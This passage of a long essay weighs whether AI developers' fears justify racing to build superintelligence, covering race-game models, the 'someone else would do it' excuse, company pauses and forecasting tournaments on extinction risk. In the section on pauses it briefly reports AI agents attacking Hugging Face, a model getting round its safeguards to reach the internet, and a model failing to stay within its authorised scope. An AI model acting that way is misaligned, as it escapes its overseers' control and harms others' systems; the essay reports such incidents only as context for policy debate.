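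Amodei described the arrival of powerful AI as "both turbulent and inevitable" in his essay "The Adolescence of Technology", which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) covered in January. thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, reads him as saying flatly that others will go ahead whatever Anthropic does. This is the replaceability argument, that abstaining changes little because someone else, perhaps someone worse, would build it.

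Amodei also has a more hopeful version, which he calls a "race to the top". Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, shows that it is affordable, and pressures rivals to copy it. When recruits choose Anthropic because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few of these conversations, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. thezvi likes the method but points out that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same. Amodei himself admits that a company can set an example even if it is in second place.

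### Money, status and curiosity

Developers less often mention that they might enjoy the work or get rich from it. Hinton was unusually frank about the enjoyment. At a 2015 meeting at the Royal Society in London, described in The New Yorker that November, he told the philosopher Nick Bostrom that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why he was doing the research. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet". He was echoing Robert Oppenheimer, who said of the atomic bomb that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and do it.

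Hinton had a grave objection to his own research but did it anyway because it fascinated him. He was not admitting to risking everyone's life in the next few years, since he did not expect superhuman AI before 2070. Amodei was also fascinated by science as a boy. He said in Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) that the dot-com boom hardly interested him because he wanted to discover "fundamental scientific truth".

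Amodei has been fairly open about money, at least as a problem for society. His January essay calls the trillions of dollars at stake in AI a "trap", although Quartz notes that the essay also reads as a positioning statement for his company. Dave Karpf, who has studied essays by technology executives for years, thinks money shapes all new technology. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) observes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and boasting of a $30 trillion market while its chief executive warned about racing.

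In UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, Reed Albergotti of the news site Semafor argues that a slowdown would help the labs financially, because each more capable model costs far more than the last and investors would see a clearer path to profit if the companies spent less on the race. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, opposed a slowdown.

Hardly anyone admits to wanting status or power. Altman said in 2026 that "we are close to creating a genie that can grant any wish", and according to the NDTV article, everyone wants to hold the lamp and doubts the judgement of anyone else who might. People who feel this way can still be right about their rivals. But the race argument depends on developers judging whether they are more careful than their rivals, and someone who longs to do the work, and will be rich and famous if it succeeds, is badly placed to judge that.

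### What joining the race achieves

Suppose disaster is 20 per cent likely if an ordinary lab builds superintelligence first and 10 per cent likely if a careful lab does. If the careful lab stays out, the risk is 20 per cent. If it joins and has a 30 per cent chance of winning, the risk becomes:

0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 20% = 17%

By joining, the careful lab lowers the risk by three percentage points, but it also gives the other labs a reason to hurry. If the extra competition adds three points to the risk, joining makes no overall difference, and if it adds more, joining increases the risk.

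The reduction in risk is the lab's chance of winning multiplied by the difference between its risk and its rivals'. With a 5 per cent chance of winning, the careful lab would reduce the risk by only half a point, so a lab that accepts the argument has reason to move towards the front of the race, where it puts the most pressure on everyone else. The reduction also shrinks quickly if the lab underestimates its own risk. With a 30 per cent chance of winning, a lab that thinks its risk is 10 per cent when it is really 18 would reduce the overall risk by 0.6 of a point rather than three.

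Suppose five labs each believe they are safer than the other four. At most one can be right. If all five actually carry the same risk, whether 10 or 20 per cent, none of them reduces the danger by joining, because each would displace labs as careful as itself. Most of the labs are therefore crediting themselves with a safety gain that does not exist, and they still add to the competitive pressure.

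Musk and Altman founded OpenAI to develop AI more safely than Google, which had bought DeepMind, whose founders were also worried about superintelligence. Amodei and others left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they thought they would be more careful. Musk presented xAI in 2023 as a safer alternative to OpenAI. Anthropic may well be more careful than its rivals, but the founders of the other companies thought something similar about themselves.

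A careful lab can do good without winning if others copy it. If its example cut the rivals' risk from 20 to 18 per cent, the total would fall to 15.6 per cent instead of 17. This is Amodei's race to the top in numbers, and it is a better defence of Anthropic than the hope of finishing first. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn of the opposite effect in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), their paper on whether countries or companies should race to build human-level AI. They argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a developer who joins because others are racing helps create the situation he uses as his excuse.

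Some developers are less careful. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on human-level AI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. But only a handful of organisations can now train a frontier model. A careful lab reduces the risk only if it takes the lead from a less careful one that could plausibly have won the race.

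### Glover on "someone else would have done it"

When Hinton left Google in 2023, he used a personal version of the same argument, telling The New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that if he hadn't done his work, somebody else would have. He evidently did not think much of it, since he called it an excuse. It was also less true of him than it is of an engineer at a frontier lab today, because he kept working on neural networks through years when most of his colleagues thought them a dead end, and few others were ready to take his place. Somebody would probably have made the same discoveries eventually, but a few years' delay could have helped people trying to solve alignment.

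The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". People who say this may mean that someone else will do the job if they refuse, like a scientist who takes a post in weapons research because another applicant would accept it. Or they may mean that their contribution is too small to matter.

Glover attacked the claim about small contributions with a story about a village where 100 people are about to eat lunch, each with a bowl of 100 beans. A hundred armed bandits arrive, and each eats one villager's lunch. The next week the bandits have qualms, so each takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, although no bandit has noticeably harmed any one of them. Glover thought it absurd to consider the second raid innocent. Under his principle of divisibility, if a hundred acts together cause a harm, each has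 caused a hundredth of it.

His principle gives uncomfortable results for a large AI company. If a company with 5,000 employees raises the risk of human extinction by one percentage point, the expected deaths among 8 billion people are 80 million, or 16,000 per employee if divided equally. The shares aren't equal, and an employee who makes the models safer may have a negative one. But no employee's share falls to zero just because he is one of thousands.

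The claim about replacement is harder to refute, and Glover, who cared mainly about consequences, accepted that it could sometimes be true. He thought people should also consider the less direct effects of refusing, such as the influence on others. Anthropic, for example, can presumably find another researcher to do Coxon's old job, so his departure may have changed little about its next model, but his post reached a huge audience. The replaceability argument also applies to good work. A researcher who joins a lab to make it safer contributes only the difference between what he does and what the person who would otherwise have had the job would have done.

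### A model of the race

The arithmetic above assumed a value for the harm from extra competition. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how much safety rational teams would give up in a race to build the first powerful AI. In its model, each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is a success with probability s and a disaster with probability 1 − s.

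A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with taking risks. If μ is large, a team gains little by skimping on precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. One team could reduce its safety by a tiny amount ε.

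- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so each extra win gains it se.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and its AI is now more dangerous in those cases. That costs it ε/n.

At the equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal, so se/μ = 1/n, and therefore:

s = μ/(en)

Here n is the number of teams, e is the enmity between them, and μ is how much skill matters. If μ is at least as large as en, the teams take full precautions. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), which rises with more teams, more enmity or a smaller role for skill.

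The two other cases give each team knowledge of its own capability, or give every team knowledge of everyone's. The model's formulas for μ = 1 produce these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
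| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The race is safest when teams don't know their own or each other's capability, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. Adding teams can increase the danger, but it reduces the danger when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that gambled.

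In this model, every team knows exactly how dangerous its choice is, yet two hostile teams still settle on an even chance of disaster. A developer can therefore sincerely fear AI and keep building it without contradiction. All the teams would do better with an enforceable agreement. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, gives a payoff formula under which two teams with e = 1 can each expect half the level of safety. That is 0.25 at the equilibrium and 0.5 if both take full precautions, so an agreement to do so would double each team's expected payoff.

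The percentages depend on μ and e, which no one can measure for real companies, so the model is better for showing whether a change raises or lowers the risk than by how much. It also assumes that every team must race and that no team is more careful than another. When no team knows any team's capability and enmity is total, adding a third team raises the risk from 50 to 67 per cent. That increase is far larger than the three points by which the careful lab cut the risk when it joined, although the third team in the model has no extra caution to offset the increase.

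Some evidence suggests that people behave as the model predicts. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's last move and were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were behind. Executives may behave better than players in an experiment because they have lawyers, regulators and a reputation to consider, but they also have much more to gain from winning.

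### Has fear slowed anyone down?

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. A new version in February 2026 dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the race model, a leader likewise cuts its precautions as its advantage shrinks. The old pledge was valuable because it didn't depend on what rivals did, while the new policy constrains Anthropic least when the race is closest.

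In June Anthropic said it wanted the world to be able to "slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". According to a summary from Fudan University, the company expected a pause by one lab to achieve much less, because that lab would fall behind without making the world safer. It wanted well-resourced labs in several countries to stop together, with a way to check that they had. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) called this "pretty convenient" for a company that would keep earning billions in revenue while its competitors made no progress.

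OpenAI did pause some of its training that summer, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, on models it meant to release. It also held back its largest planned training run. "We wanted to take the time necessary", the company wrote in a post quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. It restarted the large run on 28 August. Three days later, Anthropic announced that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that these were good first steps, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

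In September OpenAI paused again, this time halting the training and testing of most of its capable models, after one of them got round its safeguards and reached the internet. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that the company said this pause set it back against competitors. At the end of the month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

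So fear does sometimes slow developers down, even when it costs them money. But the summer's pauses followed accidents, lasted weeks and ended when the company that ordered them was satisfied. A developer who thought AI was merely unreliable would have done much the same. OpenAI's decision to shelve a finished model is more impressive, because it was about to sell it. But selling an agent that exceeds its authority would also have been bad business.

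### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei published his essay of that name on 12 September. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing", as used in this debate, as controlling when AI above some level of ability gets built, which need not mean stopping. Amodei argued that recursive self-improvement had begun to shorten the time between model generations, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown that existing safeguards were inadequate. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* reports his fear that within "6 to 12 months" a slightly more capable swarm of agents could take over large parts of the internet.

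He proposed three steps. Frontier labs would first let independent evaluators work inside them, and Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on limits. For example, a model that can break into computers at a certain rate might have to pass specified safety tests before its developer trains it further. The labs could also limit computing power or the use of AI to improve AI. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreement with China, beginning with a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons and possibly ending with a full pause.

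The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed some version of the plan that day, as did Microsoft's chief executive, according to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make the danger worse, and concluded that nobody should rely on the industry to restrain itself. In his newsletter, *...Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he noted that Amodei was very concerned about this but was still not delaying the sale of shares in Anthropic.

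A company can safely take only the first step, whether alone or with its rivals. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts weigh the benefits of some agreements against their harms but treat others as automatically illegal, including those whose sole purpose is to restrict production. A court could place a deal between AI labs to slow down in the second group, and arguments about safety would then be unlikely to save it. The lawyers think a deal to invest jointly in safety research, with each company still setting its own timetable, would look very different.

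Amodei acknowledged the problem in the essay, and *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that he asked for an antitrust waiver. According to UA.News, OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. The legal worry is a good reason for competitors not to agree privately on speed, but it does not stop any of them from slowing down alone.

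China is the harder obstacle. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down too. He therefore wants stricter chip export controls and a crackdown on Chinese labs that allegedly train their models on the outputs of American ones. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* reports that the state-backed newspaper called the essay a "Cold War playbook" designed to preserve an American monopoly. Trump rejected a slowdown for the opposite reason, saying that America was ahead and that "whoever wins AI wins".

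The New Indian Express sees an unresolved tension between asking the United States to slow down and asking it to increase its lead. The race model shows how the two could be compatible, because a leader with a bigger lead can take more precautions. But the model calculates the leader's level of safety by dividing its lead by enmity, and export controls may raise both. If the lead grew from 0.3 to 0.4 while enmity grew from 0.6 to 0.8, the level of safety would stay at 0.5. The newspaper also describes a newer two-player model, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which a follower stops sprinting when it comes to fear a catastrophe more, rather than when it has fewer chips. By that reasoning, Amodei should have written more than one sentence about sharing evidence of danger with Beijing.

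Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei hasn't shown that a Chinese lead would be as dangerous as he claims. Amodei does not explain how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, or why factories, energy and alliances would matter so little. Bauschard also asks why, if AI did become powerful enough to make those irrelevant, anyone should assume that the American government would still control it.

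### Since October

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after the largest share offering in history. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) puts the amount raised at $81.3 billion. Eleven days later, Amodei published a sequel to his essay and announced that Anthropic would start pretraining its next model in January rather than November, a delay of at least six weeks. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment, and it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Smaller research projects would continue.

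After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants American law to require every frontier lab to wait longer, initially 60 to 90 days. He compares the mechanism to the control rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

This delay is better evidence of fear than the summer's pauses, because Anthropic chose it when it had no accident to respond to. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on the blog Tech Trenches, points out that outsiders cannot check the delay, since nobody else had seen the November date. Anthropic had told investors in October that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month, and the blogger accepts that there was some real delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But Anthropic kept releasing products, including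 new versions of its Fable and Mythos models ten days before the share sale. The blogger thinks it gave up more earlier in the year, when by Amodei's account it held Mythos back from February to June and probably lost a good part of a lead of several months.

Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares rose 16 per cent on the day of the essay, UA.News reports, although a major index was adding the company that day, which forces some funds to buy. Shareholders can easily forgive a six-week delay, but Anthropic does not yet know how they would react to a long one.

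Altman and Brockman replied within hours with their own essay, "Humans Must Retain Control Over the Future". They proposed a limit on how far superintelligence may surpass people. Developers could raise the limit in steps as they proved their safeguards. They also wanted common standards, so that a cautious company would not lose out to a reckless one. According to UA.News, they said OpenAI would rather give up superintelligence than lose human control of it, but they did not explain what part governments should play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

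In his sequel, Amodei says more about the race as a reason for continuing. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might get ahead, but he also cites the benefits of AI and his belief that Anthropic can build it safely. He promises to stop if that belief proves wrong. thezvi says Amodei doesn't explain how the company would recognise this, and wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. A developer who continues only because of his rivals should say yes, so if Amodei would say no, he is building superintelligence partly because he wants it built.

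## Does building AI make someone an authority on its dangers?

Amodei promises to stop if he no longer believes that Anthropic can build AI safely, which leaves everyone else relying on his judgement of the danger. Many people assume that the makers of a technology know best what it might do. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September that Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied "Wow. Oh my god", according to Prospect. The science writer Philip Ball (2026) argues instead, in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators.

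Judging whether AI could wipe people out requires knowing how the systems work, how fast they will improve, and how they will affect society, including its governments, hospitals and laboratories. AI developers know much more than outsiders about how the systems work, probably a little more about how fast they will improve, and often no more about how they will affect society.

### What developers can see

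Lab staff use models months before most other people. For example, while Anthropic was holding Mythos back, most outside researchers could only read about it. Staff also see failed tests and training runs that go wrong, which companies don't have to publish. WIRED's *The AI Safety Debate Has Lost the Plot* (2026) reports that lab workers are often said to be stunned by the advances they see.

AI developers also know the companies from the inside. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, thinks Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do soon. But Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* quotes him as calling Coxon's account a "disconcerting (and plausible) firsthand perspective" on the thinking inside two leading labs. Coxon can be reliable about what his colleagues believe even if he is wrong about what will happen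 by 2030.

Developers also seem to be speaking against their own interest, a point Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?* takes from MIT Technology Review. That makes them more likely to be honest, but they could still be wrong about the dangers, as honest people often are.

Technical skill does not settle how dangerous AI is, as LeCun's disagreement with Hinton and Bengio shows. In February 2024 Srinivas Narayanan, who led the OpenAI teams building ChatGPT, told Axios, "I just don't know" when asked about the doomers' view.

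Insiders' early access also gives them only a temporary advantage, because professors can test a model once a company releases it. If secret results were the main reason for the insiders' fear, outsiders should become more afraid as they catch up. But AI Impacts' median estimate for the worst outcome was the same in 2023 as in 2016, although models had improved enormously. This suggests that the fear does not come mainly from private information. The evidence is weak, because AI Impacts' latest survey dates from December 2024, before anyone had seen the models that alarmed staff in 2026.

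### Why people in a lab agree with each other

A lab full of frightened people may simply have hired them that way. Suppose that 10,000 people could work at a frontier lab. Of these, 1,000 expect AI to become overwhelmingly powerful and put the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent. The other 9,000 expect a fairly ordinary technology and put it at 1 per cent, so the average for everybody is 2.9 per cent. Half of the believers take jobs at the labs, because they can't imagine more important work, but only 2 per cent of the doubters do. The labs then employ 500 believers and 180 doubters, and their average estimate is:

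(500 × 20% + 180 × 1%) / 680 = 15%

The average among the people who stayed outside the labs is 2 per cent. A survey would find lab staff about seven times as worried as everyone else, even though the staff had learned nothing from working there.

Now suppose the unreleased models really are alarming, and after a year inside the labs the 180 doubters raise their estimate from 1 to 10 per cent. That would be impressive evidence, but the labs' average would rise only from 15 to about 17 per cent. It is therefore more useful to know whether insiders who arrived unworried have changed their minds than how worried insiders are overall.

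In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a selection effect among AI researchers. They write that one of the main reasons people enter the field is the belief that AI can change the world, and that their colleagues then constantly reinforce this belief. In AI safety circles, they add, a high estimate of the chance of doom, or "p(doom)", seems to have become a way to show commitment to the cause.

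In the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, calls the doomsday arguments "sci-fi" and says the labs find them tempting because they help to recruit "certain types of folks". If he is right, the labs' warnings help to attract staff who agree with them, and outsiders then take that agreement as confirmation.

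The believers could still be right. Most people who built aeroplanes in 1905 presumably already believed that people could fly, and they were correct. The critics are also a selected group, because someone who thinks AI is overhyped has more reason to write sceptically about it than to join Anthropic. But agreement among 500 people who arrived with the same belief, often for the same reasons, is much weaker evidence than agreement among 500 who reached it independently.

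### A tournament between experts and forecasters

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It compared 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics with 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The institute explains in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that it wanted two groups with different claims to know the future.

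The participants made forecasts, exchanged reasons and revised their answers over four stages. They competed in teams for money, and the organisers rewarded persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy. The organisers could not reward anyone for correctly predicting extinction, so on the long-range questions they rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers.

| Chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
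|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The AI experts' median estimate was about eight times that of the superforecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *the extinction tournament* explains that the organisers had hoped the two groups would converge by combining the experts' knowledge with the forecasters' judgement. The groups did not converge, and the institute reported that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

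A follow-up project brought together worried and sceptical forecasters to look for questions whose answers might settle their disagreement. Answering one of the better questions could be expected to narrow a gap of roughly 20 percentage points by only about one. The two groups were much closer on whether AI would do humanity severe harm, including but not limited to extinction, within a thousand years. The sceptics gave a median of 30 per cent and the worried group 40. Much of their disagreement seems to be about how soon serious trouble might come, so it matters who is better at predicting progress.

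By the time Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* was published, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The experts and the superforecasters had both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this a probability of 8.6 per cent and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Across that question and three other AI benchmarks, the experts gave an average probability of 24.6 per cent to what happened, and the superforecasters 9.7 per cent.

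The experts' greater accuracy on AI may be partly luck. They also expected faster progress than the superforecasters in green technology, and there they were less accurate. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the experts were again further off. Over all the resolved questions, experts forecasting on their own subjects were almost exactly as accurate as superforecasters.

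Individuals in both groups did no better than an algorithm that extended the existing trend. The institute attributes this partly to the number of questions about rare events and slow changes. Still, an outsider using a published graph may predict how fast AI will improve nearly as well as a developer.

The institute also found almost no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risks. The superforecasters' mistake about mathematics therefore doesn't show that 0.38 per cent is too low, but it is a good reason to distrust a low estimate that depends on AI improving slowly. The institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was still underestimating progress too.

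Some outsiders have made worse predictions. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander accuses the psychologist Steven Pinker of repeatedly finding it implausible, since about 2019, that AI would get much more intelligent than it already was. Alexander wrote this in anger and is not a neutral judge. AI researchers have also been far too optimistic. According to Prospect, some of the field's founders in the 1950s expected machines with human-like powers of thought within a couple of decades. No computer beat the world chess champion until 1997.

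### From a clever model to a changed world

In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because it was completely obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Ten years later, hospitals still employ radiologists and train new ones. Hinton later told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had been thinking only of image analysis. He understood neural networks as well as anyone alive, and software did become good at reading scans. But radiologists also examine patients, advise other doctors and take responsibility for a diagnosis, and he had learned little about that work from studying neural networks.

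In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, an interview with Mounk, Narayanan says technologists often see AI capability rising on their charts and wrongly infer that human labour will soon be unnecessary. *AI as Normal Technology*, which he wrote with Kapoor, distinguishes between AI methods, applications and adoption, and argues that each moves at its own speed. Mounk remembers somebody, now very famous in Silicon Valley, who pointed at a green field in 2017 and said robots would be building skyscrapers there in 18 months.

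The radiologist example applies only in part, because a machine that wanted to kill everybody wouldn't have to wait for hospitals to adopt it. But it would still have to act in the physical world, and Talking Points Memo reports that Marcus complains that most insiders who predict extinction know very little about the fields that could produce it.

The usual example of a danger from AI is that it could help someone make a pathogen. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, compares making one to building a Lego model without instructions. He says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that the temperature, the order of the steps and the surroundings all have to be right, and that if it were easy, designing drugs would be too. Steph Guerra, a biologist at the research organisation RAND, is more worried.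 According to Mediafax, she thinks tools that help scientists plan experiments could reduce the time and skill an attacker needs. Xing and Guerra disagree about the size of the danger, but both know things about laboratories that few programmers do.

RAND's researchers also looked at nuclear war. According to the Los Angeles Times, they concluded that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because command systems have strict safeguards. They thought this could change if armed forces made AI part of the decision to launch, or if AI gained unauthorised access. AI developers have no special insight into whether generals and governments will give AI a role in launch decisions.

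Stuart Russell gives the best reason for not demanding a detailed scenario. He told AFP's *Doomsday tech* that chimpanzees asked how humans could wipe them out probably wouldn't give all the right answers. His point is fair, but it also limits what developers can claim to know. If people cannot foresee how a superintelligence would act, machine-learning engineers can't either, and a biologist's doubts about one route to extinction are little evidence against the others.

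### Dangers that developers overlook

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, fears that people will trust AI with work it does badly. She told WIRED that many people in the nuclear sector are willing to use AI models in their operations, and that such an unreliable system could lead to catastrophic failures. She called the problem "incredibly urgent". This danger comes from unreliable AI rather than superintelligence, and a company that sells models has an obvious reason not to dwell on it.

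Khlaaf has less patience with talk of extinction. She says safety engineers estimate how many people a failure might harm before they decide whether a system is safe enough, and they don't engage with extinction because "there are no numbers to back it". She told Scripps News that scientific claims must be falsifiable. Hubinger's estimate of a 10 per cent chance of disaster is hard to falsify, because it could have been correct even if everyone is alive in 2036. But Khlaaf's method works best on machinery with a record of failures, and when a technology is new, engineers may be unable to calculate a real danger.

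The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made a related complaint to AI researchers in her keynote at the NeurIPS conference in San Diego, "Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?" According to Landymore's *AI Industry Insiders Living in Fear of What They're Creating*, she argued that researchers were concentrating on a hypothetical general intelligence and neglecting problems such as addiction to chatbots. An audience member objected that people already knew about those problems. Tufekci replied that she didn't see discussion of them, and that people kept talking about "mass unemployment versus human extinction".

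Alex Reisner, who reported on the conference for The Atlantic, noticed the same thing in Bengio. According to Landymore, Bengio warned that people might one day use powerful AI to influence public opinion, but did not mention that fake videos were already doing so.

This criticism goes too far when applied to AI researchers in general. O'Donovan and colleagues found that few of them rank extinction as their greatest worry. Reisner himself wrote that many developers think about the technology's tangible problems, while its most prominent figures talk in public about imagined ones. Journalists can partly correct this by quoting different people. Prospect reports that Emily Bender wants them to draw on "many different kinds of expertise". A psychiatrist who treats heavy users of chatbots may well know more about the dangers of heavy use than the people who trained the model.

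### Can anyone put a number on extinction?

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any of these experts can say how likely extinction is. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and that none works for extinction caused by AI.

- Past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Nothing similar enough to extinction by AI has ever happened, and the disappearance of other animal species says nothing about whether people will lose control of a superintelligence.
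- A theory. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but they can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and use physics to estimate how large a dangerous one would be. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its regulation will develop.
- Personal judgement. People may reasonably trust a forecaster who can't explain a hunch but has often been right. Narayanan and Kapoor think no track record could justify such trust about extinction.

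They support the claim about track records with a thought experiment. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event. Forecaster G does too, but never gives a figure below 1 per cent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, the two forecasters differ on only one question in a hundred, and by less than a percentage point. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, which is commonly used, their average scores differ by roughly 0.0001. Luck makes an average over N forecasts vary by about √(0.1/N), so N must be about 100 million before F reliably comes out ahead. A forecaster could therefore say 1 per cent when the true probability is one in a million, and an ordinary track record would not reveal the error.

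The enormous number of questions needed to judge a forecaster depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a forecaster, G, gives a 1 per cent chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million. If G were right, the chance that none of them happened would be just under 5 per cent, so 300 well-chosen questions would already make G look bad. Narayanan and Kapoor's other objection to track records is stronger. Someone who is good at forecasting elections, or even asteroids, has not shown skill at forecasting superintelligence.

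Narayanan and Kapoor conclude in an essay that developers and forecasters have no special knowledge that makes their hunches about extinction better than anybody else's. They reject restrictions on AI development and would rather see governments adopt policies that help even if the risk is negligible. In September 2026, *At a glance*, the guide to their newsletter, still listed the essay among their foundational ones. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor in Canberra, agrees at least about the numerical estimates of the risk, which he told AFP are "absolutely unscientific".

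A reader of the 2024 essay commented that if nobody knows the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, or that they would "increase x-risk", as the essay claims. Good policies should also help if the risk turns out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom. This is a reasonable political principle, but it only determines who has to argue first and doesn't make the size of the risk any less uncertain.

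A government also acts on some estimate of the probability of extinction, whether or not it states one. Suppose it values each life at $1 million and counts only the 8 billion people alive today. Extinction would then cost $8,000 trillion, and a measure that cut the risk by a tenth would be worth $800 trillion times the probability of extinction. If the measure costs $80 billion, it is worth having when that probability is above 0.01 per cent. If it costs $8 trillion, the probability has to be above 1 per cent.

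A government considering the $80 billion measure needn't decide whether AI experts or superforecasters are the better guides, because both groups' medians from the tournament would justify the spending. If the measure cost $8 trillion, the government would have to decide, because only the AI experts' median is high enough to justify that price. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such calculations because multiplying a guess by billions of lives can justify almost any policy. The calculations also depend on knowing how much a measure would reduce the risk, which may be harder to estimate than the risk itself.

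Even Narayanan and Kapoor have a rough idea of what counts as a high p(doom). They mention that Lina Khan, then chair of America's Federal Trade Commission, considered herself a techno-optimist because hers was only 15 per cent. They write that this is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call techno-optimistic, which puts their limit for techno-optimism at about 0.015 per cent. The $80 billion measure would still be worth its price at that probability.

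## Do the warnings show that developers cannot build AI safely?

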